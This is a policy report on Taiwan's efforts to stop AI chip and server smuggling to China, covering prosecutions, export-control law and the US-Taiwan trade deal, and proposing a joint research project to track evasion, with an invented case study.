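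Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine. They called Chang the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of two of its former employees. The court had not reached a verdict by 8 December, when EconoTimes described the charges as still subject to court review.

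A search for these companies in public records should start with their Chinese names, because their English names vary. EconoTimes calls Flying Tiger "Feihu" and Albatron "Qingyun", and an English search for one version would miss records that use the other.

The evidence was again split. Super Micro had a statement that the servers would stay in Taiwan, while customs had declarations showing servers leaving. Neither record looked suspicious on its own. If server builders had to report the serial numbers and declared locations of their most powerful machines to the trade administration, and exporters had to declare serial numbers too, customs software could flag the contradiction before the shipment left. That would have been much easier than tracing the servers in Indonesia, though it would not catch an exporter who described the machines as something else.

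### Why prosecutors charged breach of trust

The eight people accused over the exports face charges of breach of trust and forgery because the export itself was not a crime in Taiwan. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June, says Taiwanese authorities warned potential sellers about American rules but did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime.

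On 21 May, the day prosecutors asked a court to detain the first three suspects, the trade administration told companies to obey both Taiwan's export controls and those of "major countries" (曾, 2026, *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*). It also warned them not to use false documents, swap goods or change labels. Taiwan could prosecute the use of false documents but not the breach of American rules.

Breach of trust is a poor substitute for an export offence. Prosecutors have to show that employees betrayed their employer, which they can do in the Keelung case because Nvidia and Super Micro had rules against the sale. If the owner of a small trading company knowingly sold its servers to China, no employer would have been betrayed. If the company also filled in its papers truthfully, prosecutors might have no case.

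In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add the restricted technology to its list of controlled goods, which would make supplying it to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, according to InternetUA's *Тайвань перекриває чорний ринок ШІ-технологій для Китаю* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The penalty would be five years in prison, according to the title of Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The ministry could probably add the technology quickly, since it listed the 18 items in February less than three months after releasing them for public comment.

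A rule limited to goods declared for China would have applied most clearly to 16 of the 74 servers. The other 58 went to Indonesia or Japan first, so prosecutors would have needed to prove that the exporter knew where they would end up. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry also plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, partly to prevent transshipment through Taiwan. Such rules could apply to a server even after it leaves Taiwan, but Taiwanese officials would need Indonesia's help to find one sent there.

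### Official cooperation with Washington

The United States has had an export control officer at the American Institute in Taiwan, its de facto embassy, since 2024. BIS uses such officers to arrange end-use checks and ask local authorities for information. One officer cannot inspect many sites, but can ask Taiwanese officials about a company within days and tell them what American investigators already know.

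Taiwan has long depended on this kind of direct contact because it is outside the main international export-control groups, whose members share information about suspicious buyers. Before the chip controls, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017) found 25 prosecuted cases involving Taiwanese people or companies. It warned that Taiwan's isolation made it a target for illicit trade, and recommended that the United States and Japan keep providing training and exchanging information.

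Cooperation now extends to current cases. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 7 December 2026) reported that the two governments were investigating servers smuggled to China through third countries, and that Taiwan was considering wider export controls. Taiwanese authorities have also raided Super Micro's office in Taiwan, according to *Taiwan's Strict AI Export Controls Still Vulnerable to Smuggling* (Tsai and LaMattina). A 2002 agreement lets prosecutors on each side request evidence from the other, but there is no extradition treaty. This may help explain why Steven Chang, a former Super Micro manager who American prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, is still a fugitive.

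The two sides signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February 2026, which would turn much of this cooperation into formal commitments. Lin (2026), in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, explains what Article 5.2 would require of Taiwan:

- It would adopt new measures against the diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing hardware to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
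- It would align its semiconductor controls with the foreign direct product rule.
- It would extend its catch-all controls beyond weapons of mass destruction and start controlling intangible technology, such as software and technical knowledge.

Taiwan would also consult the United States about restricting business with companies on the American Entity List and sanctions lists.

The control on intangible technology could matter for remote poaching. An engineer in Hsinchu who designs a chip for a Chinese company exports no goods, so a system built around shipments can do little to detect or stop the work.

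The agreement needs approval from Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, and had not received it by April 2026, when Lin wrote. The ministry can list AI servers without that approval, but the broader catch-all rule and the controls on technical knowledge require what the agreement calls "necessary legal reforms".

On 20 February, eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Trump had exceeded his legal authority in imposing tariffs under an emergency-powers law, according to *美國關稅政策發展對台灣經貿之影響* (2026), a paper by Taiwan's central bank (中央銀行). The administration switched to a temporary tariff under another law. The ruling made the deal harder to value, because lower US tariffs were a large part of what Taiwan got in return for its commitments. The day after the ruling, Taiwan's leaders decided to try to keep the deal's most favourable terms, according to Focus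 Taiwan's *Premier seeks to keep MOU, 232 treatment intact amid U.S. tariff shift* (2026).

### Cost and autonomy

Taiwan's leaders have been uncomfortable about restricting the industry that made its stock market the world's fifth largest, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025) concluded that following American controls had not cost Taiwanese companies much up to early 2025, partly because Chinese customers had been stockpiling. It predicted that the American rules of December 2024 and January 2025 would have a larger effect.

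Honest companies should lose little if Taiwan makes unauthorised sales to China a crime, because American law already forbids those sales. Controls on shipments elsewhere could cost them more. Taiwan sends large numbers of servers to Southeast Asia, and an exporter who must investigate each buyer there will have more paperwork and lose some orders. The ministry could limit these costs by starting with large orders of the most powerful machines.

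Beijing can respond by penalising Taiwanese companies. WorldECR reports that it blacklisted eight Taiwanese defence contractors in 2025, as the two sides were tightening controls on each other. The Diplomat (2025) also warned that Taiwan could expose itself to greater security risks, which are for Taiwan to judge. The common objection that export controls push China towards self-reliance is weaker here, since Taiwan's controls would mostly help enforce existing American ones.

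The trade agreement gives Washington some control over Taiwan's trade policy. Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from another country for economic or national security reasons, it may notify Taiwan, which must then adopt measures of "equivalent restrictive effect" under its own law. The United States could also end the agreement if Taiwan signed a new bilateral free trade deal with China. Lin acknowledges that the agreement is unequal but sees it as a choice both governments made, and thinks it is better than relying on TSMC to follow American rules by itself.

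This argument has some merit. American controls affect Taiwan even if it has none of its own, and TSMC could face a large fine over the Sophgo chips in a process that Taipei does not run. A government that investigates its own exporters has a better claim to be consulted. Wang's proposal would also preserve some of Taiwan's independence, because Taiwan would choose which American listings to adopt based on its own economic security.

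Close alignment would also tie Taiwan to a policy that changes often. Washington halted H20 exports in April 2025 and relented a few months later. If Taiwan had made unlicensed H20 exports a crime at the time of the halt, it would have had to decide, once Washington relented, whether exporters with an American licence also needed a Taiwanese one.

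## Should US and Taiwanese research institutions track evasion together?

American and Taiwanese officials already investigate some smuggling cases together. Think tanks, universities and non-profit investigators could do something similar with public records. A small trial looks worthwhile because it would be cheap and researchers in the two places know different things. But they would see much less than Taiwan's government can, because customs declarations and TSMC's orders are closed to Taiwanese researchers too.

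### Who has proposed it?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for American and Taiwanese research institutions to work together on tracking evasion of chip export controls. The case for doing so has to draw on related proposals, most of which are addressed to governments.

Tarun Chhabra, who directs national security policy at the American AI company Anthropic, told a summit held by the Taipei think tank DSET on 6 June 2026 that the United States and Taiwan "must establish a systematic cooperation mechanism" against leaks of chips and AI models, according to Su (2026), in *Expert*. He linked this to defence cooperation and managing software supply chains, which suggests that he had governments and companies in mind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want these chips.

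Other proposals are more clearly for governments to carry out. A Taiwanese delegation called for an intelligence-sharing pact with the United States and Japan, according to The Washington Times (2025). CNAS's *Building a Silicon Bulwark* (2022) recommended that the US and Taiwanese governments give each other more legal assistance and align their export controls more closely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) recommended bringing BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies into a single US body to deal with evasion. Outside researchers could send evidence to that body, but it would not be a joint project with Taiwan.

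Several think tanks have suggested sharing data. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* (2023), from a working group it ran with the Asia Society, proposed a US-funded centre for data on the chip market, modelled on the agency that publishes American energy statistics. Foreign partners that took part could use the centre's data. The group also wanted American and Taiwanese chip research centres to evaluate supply-chain weaknesses together, and BIS to make better use of private market intelligence. Combining these proposals would produce something close to joint tracking of evasion, but the group was mainly preparing for shortages and disasters.

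*Semiconductors as a Catalyst for U.S.-Taiwan Cooperation and Commitment*, from the Stanford research centre APARC, similarly recommends sharing supply-chain information. *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, proposes a working group of governments and chip companies that would discuss topics including export controls.

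China Observers' *Restraining China's Chip Rise* comes closest in wording to a tracking proposal, calling for a US-led "transparency mechanism to track chip-related dependencies on China". That mechanism would look for Chinese chips in other countries' products, so it would track goods leaving China rather than restricted goods entering it. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Better Ahead Than Red* (2025) also proposes looking for Chinese suppliers, by mapping supply chains from customs data and then tracing each layer of component makers. Researchers could use much the same method to look for hidden Chinese customers.

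### What could each side contribute?

American groups such as C4ADS have experience with Southeast Asian trade data and Chinese procurement records, and are closer to the American courts, Congress and Nvidia. Taiwanese researchers know the local industry, including companies that an outsider might never think to check. DSET's study of Huawei's suppliers, for example, found Taiwanese companies that provided chemicals and waste management as well as cleanrooms.

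The Global Taiwan Institute argues that Taiwan is "arguably better equipped than any country" to map critical supply chains, partly because it still does so much business with China. This is a better argument for involving Taiwan's government and companies than its think tanks. Language is a smaller advantage than it seems, since some American researchers work mainly from Chinese sources. A Taiwanese institute can add local work, such as visiting a registered address, interviewing engineers, attending a hearing in Keelung, and recognizing that two companies with different English names are the same business.

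Researchers can also publish information that officials cannot. Prosecutors must protect open cases, and customs officers cannot release exporters' declarations. If two institutes find a suspicious company in public records, they can publish the evidence so that a bank or server distributor can check it before the next sale. Publication also exposes mistakes, because the company and other researchers can challenge the evidence.

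Taiwan's diplomatic isolation makes unofficial work more useful. When the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) appeared in May, Taiwan supported but had not signed Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Two research institutes need only a contract to work together. *Taiwan in the Hidden War* (Chen and Swanström, 2026) describes informal partnerships as an important part of how Taiwan protects its technology.

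DSET has already signed such agreements with Japanese partners. Its May 2025 agreement with a University of Tokyo research centre covers joint research on economic security, according to RCAST's *Research Institute for Democracy, Society, and Emerging Technology (DSET)*. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *IOG had signed MOU with DSET* (2025) describes a second agreement, signed in Tokyo, with discussions of drones and undersea cables. That year, the US-Taiwan Business Council (2025) also agreed to work with a Taiwanese trade association on economic cooperation. A contract on chip evasion could be similar, but with stricter rules on data.

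Funding the work should also be possible. The Global Taiwan Institute's *US-Taiwan S&T Dialogue Meets as Collaboration Efforts Between US and Taiwan Expand* (2023) describes a $6 million chip-design research programme funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Taiwanese science council that supports DSET. The two sides' unofficial embassies signed the arrangement behind it. On a smaller scale, the State Department's export-control cooperation office and a Taiwanese university institute both supported a conference described by Pacific Forum (2019).

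### What have researchers managed so far?

DSET's August 2024 report on Bitmain is the best evidence that this kind of work can produce important findings. The investigation was already international, since Chiang Min-yen spent a year on it with support from the Open Technology Fund, an American non-profit that relies on US government money, and a fellowship from SecDev, a Canadian research group. SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion* adds that Bitmain recruited Taiwanese engineers through a company called IC Link, and that its affiliate Sophgo supplied censorship tools to Beijing and five Chinese provinces.

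Two months after the report, TechInsights' teardown exposed Sophgo's orders from TSMC. Culpium's *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* credits DSET with showing the connection between Bitmain, Sophgo and Huawei. In the volume edited by Chen and Swanström, Chiang himself writes that open sources were enough to trace the connections.

The warning may not have been clear. Chiang's own summary for The Diplomat in September 2024 does not name Sophgo, and mentions Huawei only as a customer that TSMC had lost. SecDev quotes him asking how TSMC's chips ended up in banned products, but nobody outside the scheme knew this had happened until October. DSET had probably identified the right family of companies without establishing that one of them was buying chips for Huawei.

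Finding the evasion even slightly earlier would have been valuable. If TSMC made the Sophgo chiplets at a steady rate from January 2023 to October 2024, stopping two months earlier would have denied Huawei about 90,000 of its roughly one million processors, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Production was surely less even than that, but two months would have mattered under any plausible schedule.

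An older study is less encouraging. In 2017 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies searched public data, including the leaked Panama Papers on offshore companies, for evidence of Taiwanese weapons-related smuggling that nobody had prosecuted, and found none. There may have been little to find, or careful smugglers may leave few traces in such records.

The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), which is affiliated with Taiwan's defence ministry, contributed chapters on Chinese military AI and cyber espionage to Chen and Swanström's volume. INDSR analyst Lin Chia-yi argued that Taiwan should be precise in its use of chip export controls to avoid a backlash (Taipei Times, 2025). This work is useful background for a tracking project, but it is more policy analysis than investigation.

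*United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023) is a joint report by two American organisations, the Project 2049 Institute and the US-Taiwan Business Council. They interviewed American and Taiwanese companies about possible disruptions, and the Taiwanese companies worried most about Chinese aggression. Companies have good reason to discuss that risk with outsiders, but they may be much less open about a suspicious customer, such as one that ordered 60 servers without having anywhere to run them.

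### Two precedents

Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to monitor sanctions on North Korea, after Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that had done this work. The team's first report, in May 2025, found that North Korea had sent Russia millions of rounds of ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles. Its second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency in the first nine months of that year.

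The reports restored a public record that Russia had tried to end, but it is hard to show that they changed much else. The team cannot impose sanctions, and Russia can block new ones at the United Nations. The US Treasury sanctioned several North Korean bankers two weeks after the second report, but it had sanctioned similar people for years. Research institutes would also lack the intelligence that governments give the team. But they could copy the team's durability. If a new government in Taipei cut DSET's funding, an American partner could keep the records and continue publishing.

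The KSE Institute's work is a closer match. The institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, studied Russian imports with an international expert group led by Andriy Yermak, then head of Ukraine's presidential office, and Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia. Ukrainian investigators took apart captured weapons and recorded the foreign parts. Economists then looked for the same types of goods in Russian trade data.

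Their January 2024 report, *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, covered about 2,800 foreign components, most of them from American companies. It found that Russia's imports of the goods most needed for weapons had fallen only about 10% from pre-sanctions levels, while imports in a wider category of critical components had fallen almost 30%.

The following month Elina Ribakova, one of the economists, testified before a US Senate subcommittee, which later questioned executives from four American chip companies. The research therefore helped put pressure on manufacturers, but its effect on Russia's imports is less clear. In December 2023 the United States took an important step by threatening to punish foreign banks that financed the trade. This was before the report came out, but the expert group had been publishing recommendations since 2022.

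Researchers studying China would have a harder job. Ukraine had thousands of captured parts, many with legible markings, and the trade data listed buyers and sellers. Almost nobody outside China can open a server in a Chinese data centre. The nearest equivalent is the TechInsights teardown, which covered one processor.

### How a small project could work

Two institutes could start with about six researchers and track no more than 30 companies in the first year. Their main tool would be a shared list of these companies. Each entry would give the company's Chinese name, known English spellings, registration number, and directors with dates, along with a saved copy or reference for every source. It should also state the best innocent explanation for anything that looks suspicious, so that somebody has to test it.

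The institutes would need strict standards of evidence, because most companies that look odd are honest. Suppose Taiwan had 2,000 companies trading in servers and 20 of them diverted hardware. A screening method that caught 80% of the guilty companies and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones would flag 16 guilty companies and 99 honest ones, so only 14% of the flagged companies would be guilty. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about 13 guilty companies and 5 honest ones, so more than a quarter of the remaining companies would still be honest.

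The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two databases that copied the same company register count as one source. The institutes could grade each claim separately, since a company's address may be certain while its role in smuggling is a guess:

| Grade of claim | Evidence needed | What the institutes may do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | One record, with a plausible innocent explanation | Keep investigating privately |
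| Supported | Two records of separate origin that point the same way | Refer the claim to officials, then ask the company about it |
| Documented | An official record of that exact fact, or a serial number that the manufacturer confirms | Publish the claim with the company's name |

Companies that sell trade records often forbid customers from passing them on, so each institute should keep the data it buys to itself and put only its findings and reference numbers on the list, as far as the licence allows. Neither institute should accept confidential TSMC orders or Nvidia customer files from an employee, because both the employee and the researchers could be prosecuted over trade secrets. An employee who wants to report a crime can go to the authorities.

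Before publication, a researcher from the other institute who has not worked on the case should try to prove the innocent explanation. Lawyers in the United States and Taiwan should read the text, and the company should get two weeks to reply. Governments and funders should have no power to change the findings.

The institutes should tell officials before asking a smuggler for comment, however, because the request would give the smuggler a chance to move the servers. They could send supported claims to Taiwan's trade administration and the BIS officer in Taipei on the same day, and then wait 60 days. Either government could ask for one extension. Without a limit on the delay, an official could bury an embarrassing finding by never closing the case.

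### An invented example

Maple Ferry Systems and all the other companies and events in this example are invented. A Taiwanese researcher notices that Maple Ferry is eight months old, has very little capital, and has a director who used to sell servers for a large distributor. The researcher enters the company as a lead. These facts could be innocent, since many new trading companies are small and people often start businesses in the industry they know.

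The American partner then finds customs records showing that Maple Ferry sent 40 eight-chip servers to a company in Vietnam for $12 million. Over the next two months, the Vietnamese company sent 12 servers of the same model to Hong Kong. Both sets of shipments are documented, but the records contain no serial numbers, so the claim that the 12 servers came from Maple Ferry is still a lead.

Next, the Taiwanese researcher finds that the Hong Kong buyer shares a director with a Shenzhen dealer. That dealer recently won a Chinese university's contract for the same model of server. Trade data and a procurement notice now support the claim that the Vietnamese company is supplying the Chinese market. Nothing yet suggests that Maple Ferry knew about it.

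The institutes refer the case to both governments. Unlike the researchers, officials can ask the manufacturer for serial numbers and Taiwanese customs for Maple Ferry's declarations. After 60 days the officials have said nothing, as often happens, and the institutes write to the companies. The Vietnamese company replies that four of the 12 servers were faulty and went to Hong Kong for repair. It provides the paperwork, and the manufacturer confirms the four serial numbers.

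That leaves eight servers, containing 64 chips, unexplained. The institutes publish the Vietnamese company's name, the shipments, its reply and the four confirmed repairs. They do not call the company a smuggler, and they leave out Maple Ferry, which may simply have sold servers to a customer that resold them. This is a modest result for several months' work, but a distributor could now ask the Vietnamese company about the eight servers before selling it more.

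### Leaks, infiltration and retaliation

A list of suspected smugglers would be an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. Since 2020, Taiwan has prosecuted 159 people for spying for China, according to Chen and Swanström. Tech4Gamers' *China Wants A Piece Of The Semiconductor Industry*, citing the security company Proofpoint, reports that hackers linked to China have targeted financial analysts who follow Taiwan's chip industry and have used stolen Taiwanese university email accounts to pose as job seekers. The Institute of Geoeconomics, DSET's Japanese partner, has warned about emails impersonating its staff.

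Background checks and good security would help, but the institutes should assume that the list will leak eventually. They should therefore keep official secrets and the names of confidential sources out of it. A leak would then warn some suspects, but it would not put an informant in prison.

People in China face the greatest danger. In 2023, Chinese authorities detained five local employees of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients. The institutes should not ask anyone in mainland China to collect records for them, even though this means losing access to some company data.

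Researchers elsewhere could face retaliation too. Beijing sanctioned a former C4ADS analyst in December 2023 over research on Xinjiang. In October 2025 it blacklisted TechInsights, barring Chinese companies from working with the firm. A Taiwanese researcher with family or business in China has even more to lose. The American institute could publish the most sensitive findings under its own name, and contributors could stay anonymous. Neither step would remove the risk, so researchers should be free to decline a case.

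### Can the institutes be fair?

Most of the likely partners depend on governments that have a position on China. Project 2049, for example, lists American agencies, friendly governments and corporations among its funders. DSET has urged Washington to contain China's chip industry instead of threatening Taiwan with tariffs, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It is close to American policymakers. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House Select Committee, spoke by video at its June summit, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025) drew partly on a meeting with DSET.

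These connections help researchers get their findings noticed, but also tempt them to overlook failures by Taiwanese companies or American officials. DSET's work on Taiwanese suppliers to Huawei suggests it can resist that temptation. The institutes should still name every funder, and each should be free to publish its disagreements with the other. No serving official should lead the project. Yermak, whose name was on the expert group's work, resigned in November 2025 during a corruption investigation.

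A defamation case is a more immediate danger for a small institute. In Taiwan, defamation can be a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit, although the law protects people who had good reason to believe that what they said was true. The saved sources and the company's reply would therefore be part of the legal defence. Publishing in both the United States and Taiwan would also give a company more courts in which to sue, so the project would need insurance.

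A company's employees may know nothing about its owners. One Taiwanese engineer took a job at Blue Ocean Smart System after hearing that it was an American company, according to Gear Live (2026). A lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people called in for questioning said that some struggled to prove that they had no way to check who funded their employer. Hui He, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks that the Chinese companies hiring in Taiwan were simply following "market principles". Her view is a good reason to describe a company's conduct precisely and leave out ordinary employees' names, though the companies may still have lacked the permits that Taiwanese law requires.

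### Would it duplicate other work?

C4ADS, CSET, Epoch AI and WireScreen already study how China gets restricted chips, and the US and Taiwanese governments exchange information about ongoing cases, so another general report on smuggling would add little. The joint project should choose cases that need both Taiwanese knowledge and foreign records, such as a Taiwanese trader with customers in Vietnam or a chip designer with a hidden parent company in Hong Kong. It could start with the companies that only the United States has listed, which DSET identified by comparing the two governments' entity lists.

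After a year, the institutes should ask officials on both sides how many of the referred companies were new to them. The officials might give a number even if they could not discuss the cases. If the officials already knew about nearly all of the companies, the institutes should close the project and give their published records to a group that can use them.
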